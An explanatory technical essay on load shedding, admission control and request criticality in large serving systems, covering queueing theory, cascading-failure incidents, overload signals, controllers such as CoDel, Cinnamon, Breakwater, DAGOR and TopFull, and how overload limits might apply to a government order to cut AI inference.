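# Load shedding, admission control and request criticality in large serving systems

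## How large serving systems fail under overload

A large online service, such as a web shop, an email system or a chatbot, runs on many computers that answer messages from other computers. A message that asks for something is a request. The program that sends it is the client, or caller, and the program that answers it is the server (a word also used for the machine the program runs on). A server can work on a limited number of requests at a time, and the rest wait in a queue. Latency is the time from sending a request to getting the answer, including any waiting. Most callers set a timeout, a period after which they stop waiting and treat the request as failed.

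One click on a web page usually sets off a chain of requests. For example, the server that builds the page might call a pricing service, which then calls a database. Each waits for a response from the one it calls, so a slow database also slows every service that depends on it.

A system is overloaded when requests arrive faster than it can complete them. Overload is a common cause of outages. In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Hochstein (2026) sorts most major cloud incidents into saturation (Hochstein's term for overload), networking and security.

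### Delay near full capacity

Trouble starts before the server is full. The simplest model in queueing theory has one server, requests that arrive at random moments, and service times that vary at random around an average. In that model:

mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 50, each request spends an average of 20 milliseconds in the system. At 90 arrivals a second the average is 100 milliseconds, and at 99 it is one second. The last nine requests a second therefore add far more delay than the first ninety. Random arrivals come in clumps, and a server with little spare capacity has barely cleared one clump before the next arrives. At 100 or more arrivals a second, the queue keeps growing and the average delay has no finite value.

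Real servers tend to do worse than the formula predicts, because it treats capacity as fixed. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, which describes practice at Amazon, explains that a server loses capacity as it gets busier, because tasks compete for the same resources and the processor spends more of its time switching between them. Past some point, adding work reduces the amount the server completes.

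### Answers that come too late

Callers wait only so long for an answer, so engineers distinguish throughput from goodput. Yanacek uses throughput for all the requests sent to the server each second, and goodput for the subset that the server handles without error and soon enough for the client to use the answer. If half of all requests take longer than the timeout, that half has failed from the callers' point of view, even if the server logs them as successes.

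Suppose a server handles requests in order of arrival and completes 100 a second, while 120 arrive each second and callers give up after 1 second. The backlog grows by 20 requests a second. After 5 seconds it reaches 100 requests, or one second of work, and from then on the server answers every new request after its caller has given up. The server hasn't crashed and still completes 100 requests a second, but its goodput, the rate of requests answered in time, falls towards zero.

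Now let the server refuse 20 requests a second as they arrive. The other 100 get timely answers, and goodput stays near 100. One caller in six gets a quick refusal, where before practically everyone got nothing. (The figure is "near" 100 for two reasons. Refusing a request takes some work too, and a server that admits exactly as much as it can complete will still build up a queue when arrivals are random, so in practice it has to turn away slightly more than 20.)

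The damage also continues after the surge ends. If arrivals stay at 120 a second for one minute and then drop to 90, the server still has 1,200 old requests in its queue, and the queue shrinks by only 10 a second. The server needs 110 seconds to get the wait back under one second, and until then nearly all of its work is useless. This example assumes that callers who time out go away, but real clients often retry, and those retries can keep a system overloaded after the original cause has gone.

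Something similar happened at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that a faulty network address record made DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, unreachable from shortly before midnight. During the outage, the system that manages AWS's physical machines in the affected region was losing its leases, the records that let it start new work on those machines. Engineers restored the address records at 2:25 in the morning, and the management system began renewing its leases. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 they throttled incoming work and began restarting selected hosts, which cleared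 the queues, and by 5:28 the system had recovered all its leases. The overload had lasted about three hours, somewhat longer than the fault that caused it.

### Cascading failure

In a large service, a load balancer spreads requests among many servers. This normally protects the service, but in overload it can spread failure from one server to the next, because the remaining servers receive the requests that a failed server would have handled. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running its services, defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback, and names overload as the most common cause.

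The chapter's basic case has two groups of servers, A and B. Group A is serving 1,000 requests a second when B fails, and B's traffic raises A's load to 1,200, which is more than it can handle. A's servers run out of memory or processor time, some of them crash, and A's rate of successful answers drops well below 1,000 a second. If there are other groups, the load balancer then sends A's traffic to them. This can all happen in as little as a couple of minutes because the software that moves traffic acts very fast.

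A service that has crashed under overload may not recover until its load falls far below the level at which it failed. Google gives the example of a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because most of the servers are by then down or restarting, and each one that comes back receives more requests than it can handle and crashes again. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy at a given moment, traffic has to drop to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can stabilize. When all the servers are crashing in a loop, Google suggests letting through perhaps 1% of the traffic, waiting until most servers are healthy, and then raising the load gradually.

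A failure can also spread up a chain of services and affect far more requests than it did at first. In another of Google's examples, a front layer of servers can work on 1,000 requests at once. It receives 1,000 requests a second and each takes a tenth of a second, so only 100 of the 1,000 slots are in use. Then part of the database below becomes unreachable, and 5% of requests hang. With a timeout of 100 seconds, those 50 stuck requests a second would eventually need 5,000 slots, five times as many as exist. The front layer can then serve only about 20% of its traffic, so a fault that directly affected 5% of requests causes about 80% to fail. A shorter timeout, or an immediate error for requests to the unreachable part, would have contained the failure.

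Microsoft's email service failed around the world on 12 November 2026. The company attributed the outage to a software defect that had been in place worldwide for more than three months without causing problems, combined with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in a key network gateway had stopped responding. Automated failover, which moves traffic away from failed servers, then overloaded servers that were still working, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*. The timeline in Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) shows that service took almost 18 hours to return to normal.

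### Why adding servers is often too slow

Many services add servers automatically when load rises, which is called autoscaling. This works well when load rises slowly, as it does each day towards the evening peak. But the server in the example above lost its goodput within seconds, and few systems can start a new server, load its software and bring it into service that fast. Partly for this reason, Google's *Managing Load* recommends that user-facing services keep spare capacity. A company that runs its own hardware has to wait weeks for more physical machines.

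Adding a server for an AI model takes a long time even when the hardware is available, because each new copy of the model has to load its weights, the many gigabytes of numbers that make up a trained model. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) reports startup times of two to ten minutes, compared with seconds for a simple web server. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured about 50 seconds for small models, 160 seconds for models of around 70 billion parameters and 300 seconds for the largest. If a second, equal server takes 160 seconds to start in the earlier example, the backlog reaches 3,200 requests before it is ready, and the two servers together need almost 40 more seconds to bring the wait back under the timeout. A surge only 20% above capacity therefore causes more than three minutes of useless answers.

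Forecasts do not eliminate the risk of overload. Before the 2016 launch of Pokémon GO, its maker, Niantic, tested its systems at five times its most optimistic traffic estimate. According to Google, actual traffic was nearly fifty times the estimate.

New servers may also handle less traffic at first. Many services keep copies of recent answers in a fast store called a cache, and a new server's cache is empty, so each early request takes more work than it would on an established server. Sometimes the overload itself prevents engineers from adding capacity. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes such a case from September 2015. The database's storage servers regularly requested their assignments, the portions of the data they were responsible for, from a central service. After a brief network fault, many of them did so at once. The responses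 took longer than the time limit, so the storage servers took themselves out of service and retried. The error rate settled at about 55% of customer requests. Engineers tried several times to add capacity to the central service, but it was too loaded to process their administrative commands. They succeeded only after pausing requests to it, nearly three hours into the disruption.

### Why counting requests is not enough

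That central service had been close to its limit because each request required more work than before, which a count of requests would not have shown. Over the preceding months, customers had adopted a new feature that lengthened the lists the service had to send out. AWS acknowledged that it had not monitored the size of those lists in enough detail.

Requests per second is a useful measure of capacity only if requests take about the same amount of server time. If each request takes 10 milliseconds, a server can handle 100 a second. If one request in ten then starts taking 100 milliseconds, the average rises to 19 milliseconds and capacity falls to about 53 a second. A limit of 100 a second, which was right before the change, would now admit nearly twice what the server can handle. A limit of 53 would prevent that, but would leave the server idle about half the time when no heavy requests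 arrive.

Google's *Handling Overload* says the company's engineers also tried counting visible features of a request, such as how many records it reads, and found that these measures went out of date too, sometimes overnight with a new software version. They now describe capacity in actual resources, for instance 500 processor cores and a terabyte of memory, and measure each request by the processor time it uses, adjusted for differences between machines. Processor time alone is enough in most cases, because a memory shortage causes extra processor work in systems that reclaim memory automatically, and in other systems operators can often install enough of the other resources that processor time runs out first.

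It is easiest to know how much work a request takes after it has finished. A server that decides whether to accept a request when it arrives must estimate the work, which is especially hard for AI models because the length of the answer is not yet known.

### The main remedies

Engineers use several overlapping terms for ways of handling overload. Load shedding is refusing or dropping some requests so that the system can complete the others. Admission control is deciding whether to accept, hold or refuse a request before starting work on it. Throttling keeps the rate of requests or work below a set limit, whether or not the system is overloaded. Rate limiting is throttling that caps how many requests a client, or all clients together, may send in a given period. Graceful degradation is returning a lower-quality result that takes less work to produce, instead of failing. Google Cloud's *Design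 for graceful degradation* recommends it for periods of high load.

"Load shedding" comes from electricity grids, whose operators cut off some customers when demand exceeds supply so that the whole grid does not collapse.

In an emergency, a government might want to order AI providers to cut inference, the running of trained models to produce output, for only some traffic, much as a grid operator can cut power elsewhere and spare the line that feeds a hospital. Could such an order stop bulk jobs that nobody is waiting for, and autonomous work in which a model keeps generating its own next requests, while sparing requests whose refusal would endanger life, safety or a vital public service?

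## Detecting overload and deciding how much to admit

An admission controller, the part of a service that accepts or refuses requests, needs a signal of the service's load and a rule for deciding from it how much traffic to admit. Engineers must also choose whether to put the controller at the edge, where requests enter the service, or deeper in the chain of servers, next to the one that is running short of capacity.

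### Signals of overload

The most familiar signal is processor use, and many of Google's servers start refusing requests when it nears a set threshold. But a processor that is 100% busy may be keeping up or falling far behind. The signal that Google finds most generally useful is a count of active threads, the separate strands of work within a program that are either running or ready to run and waiting for a free processor. The server smooths this count over time and starts refusing requests when the result exceeds the number of processors. The smoothing prevents a brief burst of small tasks from triggering refusals. On a server with 10 processors, 10 active threads and 30 active threads both show up as 100% processor use, but in the second case 20 threads are waiting.

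LinkedIn looks for the same shortage with a background thread that should wake every 10 milliseconds, according to a talk summary from Conf42 (2022), an engineering conference. If the thread wakes late, other threads are probably waiting too.

Processor use doesn't reveal shortages of other resources. *Overload Control for μs-Scale RPCs with Breakwater* (Cho, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) points out that processors may be nearly idle while requests wait for a slow disk. Another problem, Yanacek warns, is that if a service sheds load and adds servers at about the same level of processor use, the shedding can keep use too low for the service ever to add servers.

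Queueing time is the time between a request's arrival and the moment the server starts work on it. DAGOR, the overload control system of the messaging and payment app WeChat, uses this measure. In *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain why they preferred it to response time, which runs from the request's arrival until the server sends its answer. Suppose a server that builds pages calls a database, and the database slows from 10 milliseconds to 300. The page server's response time rises by 290 milliseconds even if it has plenty of spare capacity, so a controller watching response time might refuse requests there unnecessarily. The page server's queueing time stays near zero because new requests still start at once. If the database is overloaded, its own queueing time rises, which shows that the overload is there.

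Each DAGOR server averages queueing time over one second or 2,000 requests, whichever comes first, and treats itself as overloaded when the average exceeds 20 milliseconds. WeChat's default timeout is 500 milliseconds, so a server can detect overload well before callers give up. Zhou and colleagues, most of them engineers at WeChat's owner Tencent, compared queueing time with response time as the overload signal on a simulated WeChat encryption service, whose three servers could together handle about 750 requests a second. DAGOR began refusing requests at 750 a second when it used queueing time. With response time and a threshold of 250 milliseconds, it began at 630, when 16% of the capacity was still free. In a test with two calls per task, response-time thresholds of 150 and 350 milliseconds did worse than 250. The best response-time threshold also depends on how long a service takes to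 do its work, so each of WeChat's more than 3,000 services would need its own.

Queueing time separates a server's own load from slowness elsewhere only while the server has threads to spare. In many programs each request holds a thread while it waits for a database, and when all the threads are waiting, new requests queue even though the processors are idle. LinkedIn's system uses the wait for a thread as an overload signal partly because it reveals slow databases and backlogs in downstream services (Barkley and Deshpande, 2022).

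An average can also rise because of one short burst of requests. QALM, an early load shedder at Uber, instead uses the shortest wait in a recent window. If even that wait is too long, the queue never cleared during the window. Uber tested QALM by sending 6,000 requests a second to one operation of a production service. Latency climbed as high as 20 seconds without QALM, while with it the service refused 20% of the requests and kept 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of answers arrive, under 400 milliseconds.

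Another signal is the number of requests in progress. A rule from queueing theory known as Little's law relates it to the other two basic quantities:

requests in progress = requests completed per second × latency in seconds

A server that handles 100 requests a second, each taking 50 milliseconds, has 5 in progress on average. If each request starts taking 200 milliseconds and traffic stays the same, that number rises to 20. A cap on requests in progress therefore responds to slower work as well as to more traffic, while a cap on requests per second responds only to traffic. *How Uber Conquered Database Overload* (Vaidya, Deshpande and Ma, 2026) gives this as the reason Uber's databases cap requests in progress. YouTube's load balancer uses a similar idea to choose servers, based on requests in progress and estimated latency. *Load is not what you should balance* (Wydrowski, Kleinberg and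 colleagues, 2023) reports that this greatly reduced errors and the longest delays compared with choosing by processor load.

The cap is hard to set. Amazon's engineers once looked for a good default limit on connections per server. Yanacek recalls that low values cut off traffic while the service still had capacity, high values let servers become slow, and a value that worked stopped working when the workload changed. Uber's *Cinnamon Auto-Tuner* (2023) instead adjusts the cap continuously, with a method adapted from network congestion control. Even a good cap misses some kinds of overload. A caller that sends few requests can still overload a database if each one writes a lot of data, so Uber added separate limits on bytes written, memory in use and traffic to any single key.

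All these signals measure a shortage of capacity. A government might order a cut in AI inference when the providers' servers had spare capacity, for example because it was worried about what the models were doing. Queues would then be short, and a controller that responds only to overload would not reject any requests, so someone would have to set the limit from outside the system.

### Dropping old requests and serving the newest first

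The simplest rules work directly on the queue. Maurer, in *Fail at Scale*, recounts that many of Facebook's worst incidents with slow responses involved large numbers of requests sitting in queues. Facebook adapted a method from network engineering called CoDel, short for "controlled delay", which limits how long each request may wait:

- If the queue has been empty at some point in the last 100 milliseconds, a new request may wait up to 100 milliseconds.
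- Otherwise it may wait only 5 milliseconds, after which the server discards it.

A queue that empties regularly is absorbing bursts, but one that has not emptied for 100 milliseconds has a standing backlog, which the short time limit clears. Maurer found that the same two values worked across a wide range of services, whereas a limit on queue length needed separate tuning for each.

Facebook combined CoDel with adaptive LIFO ("last in, first out"). The server normally takes requests in order of arrival, but when a queue starts to form it takes the newest first. In the earlier example, a server that could complete 100 requests a second received 120, and nearly every answer came too late when it took requests in order of arrival. If it takes the newest first, most requests start almost at once, and the one in six that it cannot serve waits until its time limit runs out.

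Uber used both methods in its main databases, which serve tens of millions of requests a second. The methods prevented the databases from running out of resources, but Vaidya and colleagues list several problems. The time limits and the cap on requests in progress were fixed, so engineers had to keep adjusting them by hand. Requests that had waited together were refused at the same time, so their senders all retried at once, which caused another round of overload and refusals. The queues also dropped requests regardless of their importance.

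Uber's replacement, Cinnamon, refuses a calculated share of the traffic before it enters the queue. Thomsen, Gavrilenko and Nielsen (2023), in *PID Controller for Cinnamon*, describe the rule, which comes from the kind of controller that holds a car at a set speed. About every half second it computes an error:

error = (requests that entered the queue − requests that left it − free slots) / requests that left it

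A slot is room for one more request in progress. If 550 requests entered the queue, 500 left and no slots are free, the error is 0.1, and Cinnamon should refuse more. If 500 entered, 500 left and 50 slots are free, the error is −0.1, and Cinnamon is refusing too many. The share of requests it refuses depends on both the current error and the sum of the errors over the last 30 seconds. The sum makes the rule stable. Without it, Cinnamon would stop refusing requests once the queue stopped growing and the current error fell to zero, and the queue would build up again.

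Thomsen and colleagues tested Cinnamon on two servers that together could handle about 1,300 requests a second. When they raised the load to about 6,500, the share of requests refused reached roughly 75% within 10 seconds and then stayed between 70% and 80%. Under CoDel, and under a rule that raises admissions in fixed steps and cuts them by a fraction, that share could swing by about 30 percentage points when the servers had to refuse more than half the traffic. Someone must still choose the constants in Cinnamon's rule, and the engineers found theirs in a load test that ran for days.

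Vaidya and colleagues also compare Cinnamon with limiters that issue permits at a set rate, which Uber's databases had used for some kinds of overload. With Cinnamon, average throughput under overload rose from 3,000 to 5,400 requests a second, and 99th-percentile latency for one common type of write fell from 3.1 seconds to 1.0. These are Uber's own before-and-after figures, so some of the gain may come from differences in traffic.

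### The cost of refusing

A refusal takes work. The server has to receive the request, read enough of it to decide, and send a reply. Suppose a server could answer *C* requests a second if it refused none, *D* requests arrive each second, and a refusal takes a fraction *r* of the work of an answer. If the server has more requests than it can answer, then:

requests answered per second = (*C* − *rD*) / (1 − *r*)

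When *D* reaches *C*/*r*, the server spends all its time refusing requests and serves none. The table shows the result for a server with *C* = 100.

| Work to refuse, as a share of the work to answer | 120 arrive | 200 arrive | 500 arrive | 1,000 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 96 | 91 |
| 10% | 98 | 89 | 56 | 0 |
| 50% | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI model may compute for seconds to produce one answer, so refusing a request takes comparatively little work. But Google notes that when a request only looks something up in memory, refusing it takes almost as much work as answering it. Small mistakes, such as the forgotten logging statement Yanacek mentions, can also make refusals take a lot of work. This is one reason Amazon tests its services far beyond the point where they start refusing requests.

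One remedy is for the client to hold back requests that the server would probably refuse. Google's clients use past refusals as their signal. Each client keeps a two-minute count of the requests its application tried to make and of those the server accepted, and drops new requests itself with this probability:

max(0, (requests − *K* × accepts) / (requests + 1))

Suppose the application attempted 4,000 requests and the server accepted 1,000. With *K* = 2, the client drops about half and sends 2,000, so the server refuses one request for each one it accepts. With *K* = 1.1, the client sends 1,100 and the server refuses 100. Google usually prefers 2 despite the extra refusals, because clients that keep trying find out sooner when the server has recovered. The method works poorly for clients that send requests only now and then, since their counts are too small or too old to reflect the server's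 current state.

### Breakwater: credits before requests

Cho and colleagues at MIT worked on requests that take only microseconds (millionths of a second), for which the overhead of refusal is especially high. When they ran CoDel on such a server, goodput fell as demand rose because the server spent more and more of its time receiving and refusing requests. Their design, Breakwater, holds most of the excess requests back at the clients. A client needs a credit from the server for each request it sends.

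The server sets the total number of credits from its queueing delay. In the main test the target delay was 80 microseconds, and the server updated the total once per network round trip, or about every 10 microseconds:

- If the delay is below the target, the server adds a few credits. With 1,000 clients it adds one.
- Otherwise it multiplies the total by max(1 − 0.02 × (delay − target) / target, 0.5).

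A delay of 160 microseconds reduces the total number of credits by 2%, and a delay of 800 microseconds reduces it by 18%. No single update can remove more than half of the credits.

The server also has to choose which clients get the credits. Breakwater's clients report how many requests they have waiting only when they send a request, because reporting every change would create as much overhead as the refusals the reports are meant to prevent. The server guesses demand the rest of the time, and issues extra credits because some will go to clients with nothing to send. Occasionally too many clients use their credits at once, so the server also drops requests that arrive when the delay is above 160 microseconds, twice the target. It sends new credits with its responses to avoid separate messages.

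Cho and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated clients on ten machines against a server that could handle about 850,000 requests a second. Requests took 10 microseconds on average, and an answer counted towards goodput if it arrived within 200 microseconds. They compared Breakwater with their own versions of DAGOR and of SEDA, an older design in which each client adjusts its sending rate according to response times. When demand was twice the server's capacity, Breakwater's goodput was about 6% higher than DAGOR's or SEDA's.

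The difference was much larger when demand jumped suddenly from just below capacity to 1.4 times capacity. Breakwater settled in less than 20 milliseconds, while goodput collapsed under the other two systems and took 500 milliseconds to recover with DAGOR and 1.58 seconds with SEDA. For a time, DAGOR's refusals took an average of 220 milliseconds to reach clients, far too late to be useful when an answer is due within 200 microseconds. DAGOR was not built for these conditions, although the MIT group had shortened its update period from one second to one millisecond.

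When Breakwater has fewer credits than clients, the server favours clients whose requests it is already processing, and others may have to wait. Breakwater also covers only a single layer of servers. If a server in the middle of a chain refuses a request, the work that earlier servers did for it is lost.

### Refusing at the edge or deep in the chain

Zhou and colleagues show how much work can be lost. Suppose a task has to call the same service twice, the service can handle 100 calls a second, and 100 tasks arrive each second. The service receives 200 calls a second and refuses half at random. A task succeeds only if both its calls do, which happens a quarter of the time, so 25 tasks succeed each second, although the service had enough capacity for 50. In general, if a task depends on *n* calls and each is refused with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

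DAGOR reduces this loss by giving each request a priority when it enters the system and using that priority to refuse the same requests at every server. Each server also includes its current priority cut-off in every response, so the servers that call it can drop requests it would refuse instead of sending them. In Tencent's tests, tasks that made two calls succeeded about 50% more often under DAGOR than under CoDel or SEDA. The methods performed about the same on tasks that made a single call.

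Refusing a request at the edge wastes no server work, but the edge often lacks information about which server is overloaded. Uber first tried to protect its databases by limiting requests in the routing layer. Each user had a fixed quota, and each request counted against it according to the number of bytes processed. A query that searched a whole table and returned one row counted the same as a query that read a single row. The routing layer would also have needed up-to-date information on thousands of database partitions. Operators kept adjusting the limits, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the system sometimes refused healthy traffic while overloaded partitions had no protection. Uber's engineers concluded that the controller should be as close as possible to where the data is stored.

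A limit based on good information can still react too slowly. The rate limits in Airbnb's data store take seconds to adjust, long enough for queues to grow sharply when a bot suddenly floods one key with requests. Airbnb therefore added a faster load shedder that uses a measure of latency and a queue similar to CoDel.

Yanacek proposes refusing traffic in layers. A server takes on somewhat more traffic than it can handle, refuses the excess and records what it refused, so engineers can see who was affected. The layer in front protects the server from extreme volumes, using fewer resources but with less information. Amazon can also have the operating system turn away connections before they reach the server program, which uses far fewer resources than having the program refuse them.

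### TopFull: limits at the edge, information from inside

TopFull, a system from the Korean university KAIST, refuses requests at the edge based on measurements from every service behind it. It sets a separate limit for each API, an operation that outside callers can request, such as viewing a product or checking out.

Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *TopFull*, use an example to show the advantage of coordinating admission across services. Service A can handle 10,000 requests a second and service B 3,000. API 1 needs both services, API 2 needs only A, and each API receives 10,000 requests a second. If each service limits its load separately, A admits 5,000 requests a second for each API. B can complete only 3,000 of API 1's requests, so A's work on the other 2,000 is wasted, and the system completes 8,000 in all. A controller that accounted for B's capacity would admit 3,000 requests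 for API 1 and 7,000 for API 2, and the system would complete all 10,000.

To find such limits, TopFull repeats these steps every second:

1. It identifies the overloaded services by checking whether their use of processors or other resources exceeds a threshold.
2. It groups the APIs that share overloaded services, so that it can adjust separate groups at the same time.
3. In each group it picks the overloaded service that the fewest APIs use, and lowers the limits of those APIs.
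4. It raises an API's limit only if none of the services the API needs is overloaded.

A model trained by trial and error sets the size of each change, from a 50% cut to a 50% increase, based on the goodput and latency of the APIs concerned.

The KAIST group tested TopFull on Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop with 11 services, using 2,600 simulated users who each sent one request a second. TopFull's average goodput was 1.82 times that of DAGOR and 2.26 times that of Breakwater. The group had written its own versions of both systems and gave all APIs the same priority. Breakwater's lower result is unsurprising, since its designers built it for a single layer of services and the shop has several.

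Much of TopFull's advantage over DAGOR may come from faster adjustment. DAGOR lowers the amount it admits by 5% in each period of overload, so it needs 14 such periods to cut admissions in half. When there is no overload, it raises the amount by 1% of incoming traffic. In a separate test with a single API, TopFull reached its best goodput in 5 seconds and DAGOR in 27. With cuts of 10%, DAGOR took 19 seconds, and with cuts of 50% it never settled. When TopFull used fixed steps like DAGOR's, its goodput in the shop fell by 34%. If the same loss applied in the main test, TopFull's goodput there would have been only about 1.2 times DAGOR's.

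TopFull needs an accurate map of which services each API uses, and a trained model. Its developers first trained a general model for 6 hours in simulation, then trained it for another 12 hours on each running application, which cost about $97 per application. The model might need more training when the services change. At WeChat, engineers were making almost a thousand changes a day in the spring of 2018, and requests entered through hundreds of different services. Zhou and colleagues concluded that no central controller could keep up with such a system, so they left each server to detect its own overload.

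## Criticality labels and the order in which requests are rejected

The controllers described so far determine how many requests an overloaded server refuses. The server must also select which ones to refuse, and it usually lacks the information to do so. For example, a database that receives a request for a customer's record has no information about whether a purchase or a weekly report depends on the answer. Large services therefore label each request with its criticality, a measure of how much harm its failure would do, and refuse the least critical requests first.

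Rejecting the requests with the lowest criticality labels often also removes the cause of the overload. Vaidya and colleagues found that many database overloads at Uber came from low-priority background work, such as data pipelines and internal clean-up jobs. Before Uber used labels, those jobs could cause riders' requests to fail.

### Google's four levels

Google gives each request between its servers one of four labels, listed here from most to least critical:

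- **CRITICAL_PLUS** is for requests whose failure would seriously affect users.
- **CRITICAL** is the default for requests from production jobs, the programs that run live services. Users notice when these requests fail, but the effect may be less severe.
- **SHEDDABLE_PLUS** is the default for batch jobs, which process work in volume and can retry minutes or even hours later. Engineers expect some of these requests to fail at times.
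- **SHEDDABLE** is for traffic that will often lose some requests and occasionally lose all of them.

Google expects each service to have enough capacity for all its forecast CRITICAL and CRITICAL_PLUS traffic. If the forecast is right, the service rejects only requests at the two lower levels.

Under the basic rule, a server refuses requests at one criticality level only if it is already refusing all requests at lower levels. Google applies this rule when a customer of a service, usually another Google product such as Gmail, exceeds its quota of processor time. When a server is itself overloaded, it starts refusing less critical requests at lower utilization than more critical ones. Clients that hold back requests after refusals keep separate counts for each level, so a run of refused batch requests does not make them hold back critical ones.

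Each quota applies to a single customer, so the service may reject CRITICAL requests from a customer that has exceeded its quota while accepting SHEDDABLE requests from another. Quotas can also add up to more than the service can handle. In Google's example, a service with 10,000 processors allows Gmail and Calendar 4,000 each, Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000, on the assumption that they will not all reach their limits at once. If they do, the service can be overloaded even though every customer is within its quota, and only the servers' own rules for rejecting requests protect critical ones.

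Suppose a service can complete 800 units of work a second and receives 1,500, so it has to refuse 700. The table compares refusing requests in order of criticality with refusing them at random.

| Level | Arrives | Served in order of criticality | Refused in order of criticality | Served if refusal is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | 100 | 100 | 0 | 53 |
| CRITICAL | 500 | 500 | 0 | 267 |
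| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | 600 | 200 | 400 | 320 |
| SHEDDABLE | 300 | 0 | 300 | 160 |

The service completes 800 units of work whether it refuses requests by label or at random. With labels, it refuses all 300 units of SHEDDABLE work and 400 of the 600 units of SHEDDABLE_PLUS work, and users see no failures in the top two levels. Random refusal would cause almost half of the most critical requests to fail.

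The cut-off moves with demand and capacity. If CRITICAL demand rises from 500 to 700, there is no room left for SHEDDABLE_PLUS. If capacity instead falls to 550, the service also has to refuse 50 units of CRITICAL work. As long as there is room, some batch work continues. A government that wanted to stop batch work entirely would have to order providers to refuse the two lower levels regardless of load, which in this example would leave 200 units of capacity idle.

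### Why criticality is separate from urgency

An urgent request can be less important than one that can wait. Google's example is the list of suggestions that appears while someone types a search. The suggestions have to arrive almost at once to be useful, but an overloaded service can drop them because the user can still finish typing and search. A company's payroll run, by contrast, can wait until the morning but has to succeed.

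A service that ranked requests by urgency would keep serving suggestions to waiting users and reject an overnight payroll job, even though the payroll matters more. An order to cut AI inference could cause the same mistake if it treated every request with a person waiting as essential and every overnight job as dispensable.

Google's engineers have discussed adding more levels to classify requests more finely. They stayed with four because more levels would take more resources to operate, and four were enough to describe almost every service. Netflix also chose four for its internal services (CRITICAL, DEGRADED, BEST_EFFORT and BULK), since most of them receive only a few kinds of request. Uber has six tiers. Tier 0 is for a small set of infrastructure services, tier 1 for the most important user-facing traffic, and tier 5 for the least critical work.

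With so few levels, many requests share a label, so in the example above the service must still choose which 400 of the 600 SHEDDABLE_PLUS units to refuse.

### Passing the label down the chain

When a Google server has to make further requests to answer one, the new requests get the same label as the original by default. Many Google systems used to define criticality in their own, often incompatible, ways. Now the company sets the label as close as possible to the user's browser or phone, typically in the server that builds the web page, and overrides it only in specific cases. Every server further down the chain then uses the same label to decide which requests to refuse.

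*Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*, a conference talk by two Netflix engineers, Mendiratta and Fedorka, describes how Netflix labels requests by priority. Requests from viewers' devices enter through a gateway, which chooses a priority based on the operation and the state of the device and writes it into a header. A header is a short field that a server can read without processing the rest of the request, so refusing a request takes little work. In the engineers' example, the value is four characters long. Each server stores the priority and copies it into any further requests it sends.

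A Netflix service may lower the priority it received but may not raise it. For example, a service answering a critical request can mark a call for an optional extra as non-critical. If a priority is too low, engineers have to correct it at the gateway. Batch jobs that do not go through the gateway get a priority where they start.

WeChat used to let developers adjust priorities for their own services. Zhou and colleagues report that this was very hard to manage across teams and led to errors in overload control, so WeChat removed the option.

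### Refusing whole tasks at WeChat

Consistent labels matter most when a task needs several calls. In the earlier example, refusing half of the calls at random let only a quarter of the two-call tasks succeed. The loss is much worse with four calls per task. If 100 tasks a second each send four calls at once to a service that can handle 100 calls a second, the service accepts a quarter of the calls. If it chooses them at random, the chance that it accepts all four from a given task is 1 in 256. On average, fewer than one task a second succeeds, although the service could complete 25 by accepting all four calls from the same tasks.

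To complete those 25 tasks, the service would have to accept all of their calls and none from the other tasks. Calls therefore need labels that are the same within a task but differ between tasks. DAGOR does this with two numbers, a business priority and a user priority.

The business priority depends on what the user is doing. Logging in ranks highest because users can't do anything else until they log in. Payments rank above messages, and messages rank above Moments, a feed of friends' posts. After outages of similar length, users complained 100 times as much about payments as about messaging.

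The servers where requests enter WeChat look up each request's business priority in a table of a few tens of actions, which engineers change perhaps once or twice a year. Any action not in the table gets the lowest priority. At Google, a production service gets the second-highest label by default. WeChat's default gives some protection against label inflation, but if engineers forget to list an important action, servers will refuse it first.

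Business priority alone isn't enough to decide which requests to reject. Suppose a server is overloaded when it accepts messages and has spare capacity when it refuses them. Its cut-off would keep switching between accepting and refusing them, so it would reject messages more or less at random, and tasks with several calls would still fail.

DAGOR therefore also assigns each request one of 128 user priorities. It computes the priority from the user's ID with a hash function, which spreads users across the 128 values and gives the same user the same value each time. The function changes every hour. Within the hour, an overloaded server will mostly accept all of a user's requests or refuse all of them, and over the day the high priorities go to different users.

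WeChat also tried computing the number from the login session. Users tend to log out and back in when an app stops working, and each new login gave them a new number, which sometimes got their requests through. Zhou and colleagues worried that users would make a habit of this, and the extra logins added to the load. Logging in again does not change a number based on the user's ID.

### DAGOR's moving threshold

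Each server's cut-off is a pair of numbers, a business priority and a user priority, with lower numbers for more important requests. If the cut-off is (2, 3), the server refuses all requests with a business priority above 2, and requests with a business priority of exactly 2 if their user priority is above 3.

DAGOR's servers count how many requests arrive with each of the roughly ten thousand possible pairs, which lets them estimate the right cut-off in one step. Moving the cut-off one pair at a time would be too slow, since each step changes the load only slightly and the server has to wait up to a second to see the effect. Even a binary search would need about a dozen tries.

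Suppose an overloaded server accepted 1,000 requests in the last period. With DAGOR's usual cut of 5%, it aims to accept 950 in the next. If the cut-off is (5, 80) and about five requests arrived at each user priority, the server moves the cut-off to (5, 70), which refuses requests at ten more user priorities, or about 50 requests. When the overload ends, the server relaxes the cut-off in small steps, so it may keep refusing some requests for a while even though it has room for them.

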